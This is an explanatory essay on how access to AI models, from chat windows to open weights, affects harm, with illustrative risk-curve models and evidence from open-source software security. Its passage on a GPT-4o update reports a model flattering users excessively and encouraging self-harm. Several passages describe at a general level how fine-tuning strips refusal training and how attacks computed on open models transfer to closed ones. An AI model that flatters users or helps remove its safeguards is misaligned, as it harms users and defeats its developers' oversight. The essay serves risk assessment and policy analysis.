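# Which AI harms shrink when more outsiders can inspect and modify a model

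## What it means to have access to a model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developer, the company or laboratory that trains it, decides what everyone else may do with it. Some developers only let people send questions to a model that runs on the developer's own machines. Others publish the whole model for anyone to download. Some outsiders (people the developer neither employs nor directs), such as researchers and customers, use this access to find flaws the developer missed, such as biased answers, while others use it for fraud or worse. People often argue, as they do about software, that more scrutiny means less harm. Whether this is true of AI models depends a good deal on what kind of access outsiders have.

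### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Having the file of weights therefore amounts to having the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it handles a particular input. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used.

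Developers fine-tune models to decline harmful requests. This is called refusal training, and it changes the model's weights. External filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a private copy of the model can leave out the filters, but has to train the refusals away or get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

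### The ladder of access

The table orders the common forms of access by depth, meaning what an outsider can do with the model.

| Form of access | What an outsider can test | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Querying through a chat window or programming interface | How the model answers any prompt the outsider thinks of | Only the prompt |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Only the prompt |
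| Hosted fine-tuning service | Whether a little extra training brings back behaviour that the developer trained away | A private variant, by whatever methods the developer offers |
| Gated weights, for approved people | Activations, and attacks computed from the model's internals | Anything in the outsider's own copy, within the agreed terms |
| Open weights, for anyone | The same, without asking permission | Anything, safeguards included; the outsider can also pass the result on |
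| Open weights with data and code | Whether a flaw came from the training data or the training method | The training itself, for those who can afford to repeat it |

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, but a chat window shows only the word chosen. An outsider who can see the probabilities can tell whether a refusal was nearly certain or about as likely as not, and can reword the prompt to change those probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes many such attacks as inefficient ways of estimating the gradient, which is the direction in which to alter an input to change the output most. Someone with access to the weights can compute the gradient directly.

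Outsiders can modify a closed model if its developer offers a hosted fine-tuning service, which lets them change the model's behaviour while the developer keeps the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that OpenAI offered such a service for its closed model GPT-3.5 in January 2024. Fine-tuning through a hosted service costs more and is more restricted than working on one's own copy, but customers can still use it to weaken a model's safeguards.

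Limits on who may use a model's gated weights are difficult to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite the release of Meta's first LLaMA model as a demonstration. Meta gave the model to researchers who applied for it in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

Few releases reach the bottom row of the table. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is typical. NVIDIA lists the size, collection method and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. The missing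 data limits what outsiders can learn about bias in particular, because researchers have to compare a model with its training data to tell whether it amplifies the data's biases.

The ladder is a simplification, because the last row does not require the access in the rows above it. A developer can show an auditor its training data without sharing the weights.

### Depth and breadth

Breadth of access is how many outsiders, and which kinds, have access at a given depth. Suppose one developer gives its full weights to five auditors and another opens a chat window to a million people. Both have widened access. The auditors can compute attacks and inspect activations, and a contract can bind them, so they add little risk of misuse. But they will mostly look for problems somebody has already thought of. The chat users can only send messages, but they have languages, occupations and grievances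 that no audit team has, and a few of them have bad intentions.

There is some evidence that wider access alone uncovers flaws. Kapoor and colleagues point to the history of digital technology, in which wider scrutiny, including by members of the groups most harmed, revealed problems that developers had missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They did not need the weights to notice the problem, but only OpenAI could withdraw the update, which it did by restoring the earlier version.

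Publishing a model's weights tends to give more people access to its internals and also let more people use it through a chat window. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could host the model too, so more people could chat with it.

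### What auditors can detect

An audit is a structured test of a model against stated requirements. In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of audit by what the auditor gets to see.

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. For example, an auditor can test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by posing as a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in another and asking the same question in both. If the answer shifts to suit the user, the auditor has found sycophancy, but an unchanged answer shows little because another pair of prompts might still expose it. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a model is free of such failures.

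White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. An auditor with the same worry can now train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, which is better evidence against pandering than a list of passed tests. But a probe may fail because it is too crude, and a successful one doesn't show sycophancy, since a model can represent the user's politics without using them in its answers. Casper and colleagues accept that these techniques are imperfect.

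An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model. Refusal training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can restore it. Someone intent on misuse would follow the same procedure, so an auditor who tries it before release finds out what the model would do for a person who had removed its safeguards.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was developed, including its training data, code, documentation, and the developer's own test results. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, and content related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. An auditor who queries a finished model might suspect that its training data contained such material, but with access to the dataset, the auditor can confirm this and trace the material to a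 source.

The paper argues for deeper audits at a time when developers mostly offered outside auditors black-box access, but it does not dismiss black-box audits. Prompts written or guided by hand are among the most effective attacks on language models. Access to an open model can also substitute for access to a closed one. Researchers found several of the best attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Developers can also allow white-box audits without handing over the model's weights. Auditors can run tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.

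### What sets open weights apart

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get hold of the model. They can customise it more extensively, by fine-tuning it, compressing it or cutting parts out. They can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital, for example, does not have to send patient records to the developer. The developer cannot take the model back once copies exist. By default, the developer also does not see what people do with it, which makes monitoring and moderation difficult.

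Most of these can both reduce and increase harm. Customisation lets a company correct the model's behaviour in its own language without waiting for the developer, but it also lets others train the model to stop refusing requests. In their 2026 paper on open-weight risk, Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper-resistant design can at most make this laborious.

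Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but it cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Yet scientists need copies that nobody can withdraw in order to repeat experiments, and developers of closed models regularly retire versions that published studies relied on. Developers lose only part of their ability to monitor open models, because many people run them on commercial hosting platforms, and those hosts know which models their customers use and could cooperate with the developer.

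None of the five properties shows that a given release does harm on balance. To judge that, Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search.

### Downloadable and usable

Someone may be able to download a model but lack the means to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which includes the means to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skills) and utility. Under utility they note, for example, that sparse documentation can limit research.

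Kimi K3 shows how much access can depend on hardware. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly stored at four bits each. That works out to 1.4 terabytes, though AMD puts the actual file at about 1.56. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one word, but the selection changes from word to word, so in ordinary use the whole set has to sit in fast memory. AMD ran one instance on eight of its MI355X data-centre processors, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, compared with about 32 on a high-end gaming card. For serving many users, Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, according to the cloud company Northflank, and it has published no minimum.

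Even models much smaller than K3 are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a seventh of K3's parameters, would cost at least $200,000 even at reduced precision. Modifying a model takes more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning of that Llama model needs 3.25 terabytes, four times what its weights occupy at their original precision. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less, but the resulting model sometimes performs worse.

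These costs can shut out a university group that wants to study the model's internals, but they do little to stop a well-funded attacker. Renting reduces them but puts a host between the user and the model. Small models also reduce them. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published cut-down versions of its reasoning model R1, the smaller of which run on a personal computer. According to a September 2026 Mozilla report, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a general capability index, and the best model for a single processor scored 23 points below. In the report's survey of 1,411 developers, infrastructure cost was the most common complaint about deploying open models, at 27%, while 18% named difficulty in fine-tuning or customising.

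### Who publishes strong open weights

In late 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared releases on a common scale on 3 December. The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 whose weights came out in November. It scored 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's two-day-old Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open models, including GLM 5.3 from China's Zhipu, Mistral Large 4 from France and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Chinese open models are also widely used. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten busiest models in August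 2026 had open weights, and Mozilla identifies seven of those eight as Chinese-built.

The size of the lag depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Amazon's figures for Ergo's rivals fit that pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but trailed it by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon had kept private. Amazon wrote and ran the private test, competes with Moonshot and owns a stake in Anthropic, so the exact margin deserves some caution.

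## How harm can fall, rise or change direction as access widens

A risk curve plots the expected harm of one kind against the breadth or depth of access to a model. The curve could slope downward throughout, slope upward throughout, or change direction, which makes it non-monotonic. The view that more scrutiny means less harm implies that it slopes downward throughout. Breadth is easier to plot than depth because one can count outsiders. The rungs of the access ladder have an order, but nobody can say how much deeper the access is with a copy of the weights than with a fine-tuning service.

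### The argument in five premises

The case for scrutiny is a chain of claims, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold:

1. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss.
2. The outsiders report those flaws to someone who can act on them.
3. Someone repairs the flaws.
4. The repairs reach the copies that people use.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the misuse that the same access adds.

The first four premises held for the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Ordinary users noticed the problem and complained publicly, OpenAI acted, and because OpenAI ran every copy of the model, restoring the earlier version fixed them all. One success doesn't show how often the chain of premises holds, and each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

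A fair test of the first premise would compare dated records of the flaws that outsiders and the developer's own testers found, so the developer would have to open its internal files. A list of outsiders' findings is not enough, because the developer's testers may have already known about those flaws or been close to finding them.

The second premise is hard to test because a flaw that someone finds but doesn't report leaves no record. A person who discovers a jailbreak may prefer to use it. Researchers could get an estimate by planting known flaws in a model, letting people examine it, and counting how many they report, although people who know they are in an experiment may report more than they otherwise would.

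A developer can block one reported prompt without fixing the underlying fault, so someone has to check the repair by repeating the original test with variations. Some faults may be impossible to repair. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that certain bugs in open-weight models might not be easy to spot or fix, and that people may not apply available patches.

That last worry concerns the fourth premise, which requires figures on the versions people are running. The developer of a closed model has these figures. With open weights, no one can ensure that every copy receives a safety update, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments. Download counts for a repaired version are a poor substitute for usage figures, because people keep running old copies.

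The fifth premise needs the most support because someone has to estimate both the harm avoided and the misuse added, in comparable terms and relative to what would have happened without the access.

Partial failures in the middle of the chain compound. Suppose outsiders report 80% of the flaws they find, someone repairs 70% of those, and the repairs reach 60% of the copies in use. Then the repairs stop only about 34% of the harm from the flaws outsiders found.

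### An illustrative model

A small mathematical model shows how the premises combine. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and no study has estimated them for a real AI system.

Suppose a developer admits n outsiders. Before anyone comes in, the model's flaws do B units of harm. Each outsider has the same small chance k of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − k)^n, which for small k is very close to e^(−kn), where e is about 2.718. Let r be the share of found flaws that someone repairs, counting a flaw as repaired only once the fix has reached the copies in use, so that r bundles premises two to four. The remaining flaw harm is then

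B[1 − r(1 − e^(−kn))].

Each outsider also adds m units of misuse harm on average, which comes to mn in total.

Now consider admitting one more person. The newcomer removes about rkB·e^(−kn) units of flaw harm and adds m units of misuse harm. The benefit shrinks as n grows, because earlier arrivals have already found most of what there is to find, but the cost stays the same. If r is greater than m/(kB), the first arrivals do more good than harm, and total harm is lowest where benefit and cost are equal, at

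n = (1/k) ln(rkB/m).

If r is smaller than m/(kB), even the first outsider does more harm than good.

With B = 100, k = 0.01 and m = 0.1, harm falls from 100 to about 33 at n = 230 if every found flaw is repaired for good (r = 1). By then outsiders have found 90% of the flaws, so additional outsiders mostly add misuse, and harm is back near 100 at n = 1,000. At r = 0.5, harm is lowest at n = 161, where it is about 76. At r = 0.05, harm rises from the start.

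The table gives total harm at several values of n, rounded to whole units. The falling curve shows the case where access adds no misuse. The hump is based on different assumptions, which are explained in the next part.

| Shape | Assumptions | n = 0 | n = 50 | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | r = 1, no misuse | 100 | 61 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Dip | r = 1, m = 0.1 | 100 | 66 | 33 | 51 | 100 |
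| Shallow dip | r = 0.5, m = 0.1 | 100 | 85 | 79 | 100 | 150 |
| Rising | r = 0.05, m = 0.1 | 100 | 103 | 120 | 145 | 195 |
| Hump | r = 1, slow discovery, early misuse | 100 | 127 | 101 | 77 | 54 |

Harm depends heavily here on the share of discovered flaws that gets repaired. At r = 0.5, half of the original flaw harm remains however many outsiders gain access. Doubling every outsider's skill at finding flaws would lower the minimum harm from 76 to about 67, while repairing everything they find would lower it to 33. Advocates of openness can most easily collect evidence that outsiders find many flaws, but that evidence doesn't establish the repair rate, which affects harm more than skill at finding flaws does.

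### When attackers benefit first

Harm falls and then rises as access widens because discovery levels off while misuse keeps growing. If misuse levels off first, harm rises and then falls. That could happen if a few capable attackers do most of the damage, or if one of them publishes a tool that the others can use instead of making their own.

The hump in the table appears when misuse harm is 40(1 − e^(−0.05n)), which levels off at 40 units, and discovery slows to k = 0.002, with r still at 1. Harm starts at 100, peaks near 127 at n = 48, returns to 100 at about n = 255, and falls to about 54 at n = 1,000. A developer who gave fifty people access and measured the result would conclude that access was harmful. If harm followed the dip instead, the same experiment would make access look like a clear success, but a developer who kept widening access because of that result would eventually undo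 the gain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found a hump of this kind in conflicts where both sides increase their investment. One of their cases is the search for zero days, software vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in a system, and A and D the attacker's and defender's effort, in units that each yield one expected discovery. If neither side finds more than N, the attacker can expect A(N − D)/N zero days, the number the attacker finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed.

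With N = 10 vulnerabilities, the attacker gets 0.9 zero days if each side puts in one unit of effort and 2.5 if each puts in five. At ten units each, the attacker gets none, because the defender has found every vulnerability. At low effort the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more searching by both helps the attacker. At high effort the defender finds most of them, so more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can hold every point along a border.

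They list four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. And the attack must fail overall if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it gets through at any point.

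Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, half the interceptors work, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce five hits and a hundred produce fifty, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker. To reverse the trend, the ship would need something like a wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way.

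Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is encouraging for people who favour wide access, but it applies only partly to AI models. They vary the effort of attackers and defenders, often in equal proportion, whereas widening access may increase attackers' effort faster than defenders'. They also assume that no new vulnerabilities appear during the contest, but developers and users keep changing AI models, which can introduce some. More seriously, in their analysis a vulnerability stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, so premises two to four hold by assumption. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which cites their work, applies a stricter condition, under which an attacker can use any vulnerability that the defender has not both identified and fixed.

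If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, the attacker's expected yield at equal effort A becomes A(N − A/2)/N. With N = 10, the yield keeps rising until it reaches 5 at ten units of effort each, instead of peaking earlier and then falling, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker throughout. Where defenders are slow to repair, they may therefore never catch up.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that if attackers and defenders tend to find the same vulnerabilities, perhaps because both use the same automated tools, defenders benefit because fewer of the attackers' finds remain secret. But if well-meaning outsiders all use the same tools on an AI model, they duplicate each other's work, and a thousand of them may find little more than a hundred would.

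### Choosing what to compare a release with

The misuse term in these curves counts only marginal risk, so its size depends on what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats.

An analyst can assess how much open models add to the risk of spear phishing (fraud by messages tailored to the recipient) in six steps. The first is to describe the threat and who would carry it out, since a lone hacker and a state have different methods and resources. The second is to establish how much spear phishing happens without open models, and the third is to list existing defences, such as spam filters. The fourth is to examine the evidence on what open models add. If the filters catch fraudulent mail whether a person or a machine wrote it, making it easier to write may add little risk. The fifth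 is to consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of open models themselves. The last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. Four of the seven had no evidence at the fourth step, which covers what open models add. On their own, those four can't show that open models increase the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong.

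The six steps can also distinguish harms that people tend to group together. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities as low, partly because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They rated the risk from non-consensual sexual images as considerable, since fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them of specific people. These ratings date from February 2024. The low rating assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it shouldn't be applied to the much stronger models that followed.

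Even a complete assessment of this type covers only part of the fifth premise. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, and it doesn't count what people lose when a developer decides not to release a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six frameworks referred to comparison with competitors, some only implicitly.

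The choice can move the whole curve. In the earlier example of a dip with r = 1, if a rival's open model already enables four fifths of the misuse, the misuse added per outsider, m, falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Total harm is then lowest at n = 391 instead of 230, and the minimum is about 10 instead of 33, even though the developer's model is as dangerous as before and the same people would be using it.

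That adjustment is reasonable only if the rival's model is a substitute. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this requires that bad actors know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination.

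The comparison with a rival is even weaker for flaw harm. If one company's chatbot already gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same defect reaches additional people. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of users. The illustrative model also leaves this out because it keeps B fixed, whereas a public release brings in ordinary users along with the inspectors. If the users arrive long before the repairs, even flaw harm can rise at first.

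Measuring each release against a baseline that moves with the market can also hide how much risk accumulates. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began, although each increase looked modest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against the previous one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that seemingly acceptable increases can compound.

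One remedy is to state which baseline is in use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The post-AI baseline suits a developer deciding about a single release, who needs to know what that release would change today. Someone also needs to track how much total risk has changed over time, which only a fixed baseline can show.

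Percentages can also mislead because they leave out how common a harm already is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and therefore recommends stating added risk in absolute terms.

### Limits of the curves

The illustrative model doesn't account for differences between outsiders. A developer who admits two hundred vetted researchers before anyone else gets most of the discoveries and hardly any of the misuse, so the order of admission can matter as much as the number. Averages also hide who gains from access, which is why *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models defenders, opportunists and well-equipped adversaries separately. Deeper access, such as giving the same people the weights instead of a chat window, would probably raise both k and m, by amounts that nobody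 can determine from the ladder.

Adding flaw harm to misuse harm also requires a common unit. It isn't obvious how many biased loan decisions equal one sexual deepfake, or how either compares with a tiny increase in the chance of a pandemic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where American regulators can set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely. AI developers more often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which extra safeguards become necessary. These thresholds suit weapons-related risks better than violations of fundamental rights, which a test of the model's abilities may not reveal. It is safer to draw a separate curve for each harm. If one falls and another rises, choosing between them is partly a value judgement,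 which a total in arbitrary units would hide.

Nobody has measured a whole risk curve for any AI model. That would require estimates of harm at several levels of access with everything else held constant, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't go back and try a narrower release. The existing evidence covers only single points or short stretches of the curve, and even there it is limited. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the testing of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

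## What open-source software shows about inspection by many people

Open-source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may read, change and pass on. Supporters of open-weight models often cite its record and the programmer Eric Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. In the longer version, Raymond claims that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. The law thus combines two premises of the argument for scrutiny, that outsiders find flaws and that someone repairs them.

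Raymond argues in *Release Early, Release Often* that having more people hunt for bugs should help because they have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly to each other. Adding them therefore doesn't create the management work that adding programmers does.

Security is a harder test of the law. An ordinary bug often causes a visible failure in normal use, but a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, may go unnoticed until someone looks for it, and attackers can read public code too.

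### Why openness might help both sides equally

In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from engineers' observation that testing large programs becomes less productive over time, because some bugs turn up within minutes and others only after years. If programmers fix everything the testers find, then after t hours of testing further failures appear at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. The illustrative model in the previous section was more optimistic because it made every flaw equally easy to find.

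Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug take λ times as long to find. This slows attackers, but it slows testers by the same factor, so in t hours they remove only as many bugs as they would have removed in t/λ hours with the source open. The extra bugs left in the code cancel out the attackers' slower search.

Suppose that closing the source makes both testers and attackers seven times slower at finding holes (λ = 7), and that a program needs 10,000 hours of open-source testing before it runs for 10,000 hours between failures. After that testing, an attacker with the source needs about 10,000 hours to find the next hole. If the source is closed, the same testing achieves only as much as about 1,430 hours of open-source testing, so an attacker who had the source could find a hole in about 1,430 hours. Without the source, the attacker works seven times more slowly and again needs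 about 10,000 hours.

Anderson thinks that any advantage closed software gains from letting only the company's own testers read the source soon disappears. Dozens of employees might test a large product for a year before tens of thousands of outsiders try it. Even if the source makes each employee a hundred times as effective, fifty employees do only the work of 5,000 outsiders. On these assumptions, the outsiders find more bugs without the source than the employees find with it.

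Anderson (2005) recalled in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that some readers took the result as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The original paper lists many ways in which real conditions make the two differ. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source for places where it would work, while trying it on Windows takes laborious experiments, so attackers may exploit Linux first. Vendors' incentives can favour openness, because some companies fix nothing until publicity forces them to. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period from Anderson's team arguing about which department was to blame. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so an enemy government may study an obscure part of Linux, such as its smartcard drivers, much harder than any volunteer does.

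Anderson gives more weight to rare bugs. Suppose a system contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 of the bugs, and the chance that these include the attacker's bug is roughly one in a thousand.

### Whether finding holes lowers harm at all

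Inspection by many people is useful only if finding and fixing bugs makes software noticeably safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether it does.

Imagine that a well-meaning researcher finds a hole nobody else knows about. Publishing it along with a fix also tells attackers where to look, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix yet. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is some probability p that an attacker later finds the same hole. The attacker then exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost C_priv, until it becomes public anyway and causes C_pub. Publishing lowers the expected harm only if

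p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret exploitation does half as much damage as public exploitation, p has to exceed two thirds. Rescorla expected the secret phase to be short and to do fairly little damage, which brings the required p closer to 1.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked at how fast people discover vulnerabilities. If researchers are using up a limited stock, discoveries in any one program should become rarer, and someone else would probably have found a given hole eventually. If the rate stays constant, the stock is effectively inexhaustible and p is close to zero. Rescorla used a US government database to follow four operating systems, two of them open-source, and found no convincing decline in any. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a product. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

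Even if attackers would eventually find every hole, publishing one now makes the harm happen sooner. With future costs discounted at 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher, which he thought unlikely. He concluded that the data didn't show a benefit large enough to justify the effort, but warned that the database was in poor shape and made an exception for research into new kinds of flaw. He also said the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a hole without revealing it, which is generally impossible with open-source software but possible for the developer of a hosted AI model.

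### The evidence from OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. It is an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first, and the full history of its code is public. Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then checked old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. Rescorla had inferred those dates from lists of affected versions, which often omitted the older ones.

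Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the version the study started with. These are the informative ones, because new code could not add to them. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73, and 18 to 38) don't overlap. A statistical model fitted to the reports estimated that people had found about 68% of the starting version's vulnerabilities by the end. In the model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

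So the number of remaining vulnerabilities does fall, but slowly. The median lifetime of the original vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, which *Is open source security a myth* treats as apparent evidence against Raymond. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities and found that OpenBSD's security had kept improving, as had that of the Firefox browser between 2011 and 2020. Firefox's vulnerabilities lasted less time on average, perhaps because it has many more developers, but it also had almost ten times as many as OpenBSD relative to its size.

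These studies are stronger evidence against Rescorla's claim than for Raymond's. They cover only open software, so they can't show what would have happened if it had been closed. OpenBSD's own developers audit it intensively, and their work may explain more of the decline than inspection by outsiders does. Vulnerability reports also don't show how hard people searched, so reports could have dropped because people lost interest in the old code, even if just as many flaws remained.

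When a correspondent objected in June 2004 that different people often find the same vulnerabilities, Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Ozment (2005) collected data on such rediscoveries. More recently, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable code patterns matching four of the six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in one release. If AI tools make such overlap common, the probability of rediscovery (p) rises, and Rescorla's inequality becomes more favourable to publishing and fixing vulnerabilities.

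### Whether anyone is looking

The best-known evidence against Linus's Law is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A missing length check let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, said of the serious open-source flaws of that period that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015).

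People inspected OpenSSL's code afterwards. By the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before. The source had been open all along, so access alone can't explain the difference. A short list of known flaws is also poor evidence of safety, because it may only mean that few people have searched.

*Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) reports that 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, stayed hidden for an average of 2.1 years even though the code was public.

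People who can change code may also add flaws to it. Meneely and Williams (2009) asked whether Linus's Law or the proverb about too many cooks better described the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the change log to measure how many developers had worked on each file and how those developers were connected, then compared these measures with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely's 2011 dissertation, also covers the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. It reports that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release.

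That correlation doesn't show that extra contributors cause vulnerabilities, since central, complicated files probably attract more programmers and more flaws. It also concerns people who write code, while Raymond's claim was mainly about people who check it. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) tested his claim more directly by counting reviewers in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size, but files whose reviewers had worked on earlier security fixes were less likely to be. The first result is hard to interpret because risky files may get more reviewers. The second suggests that a few reviewers with security experience can be more useful than many without it.

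### How long to keep a flaw secret

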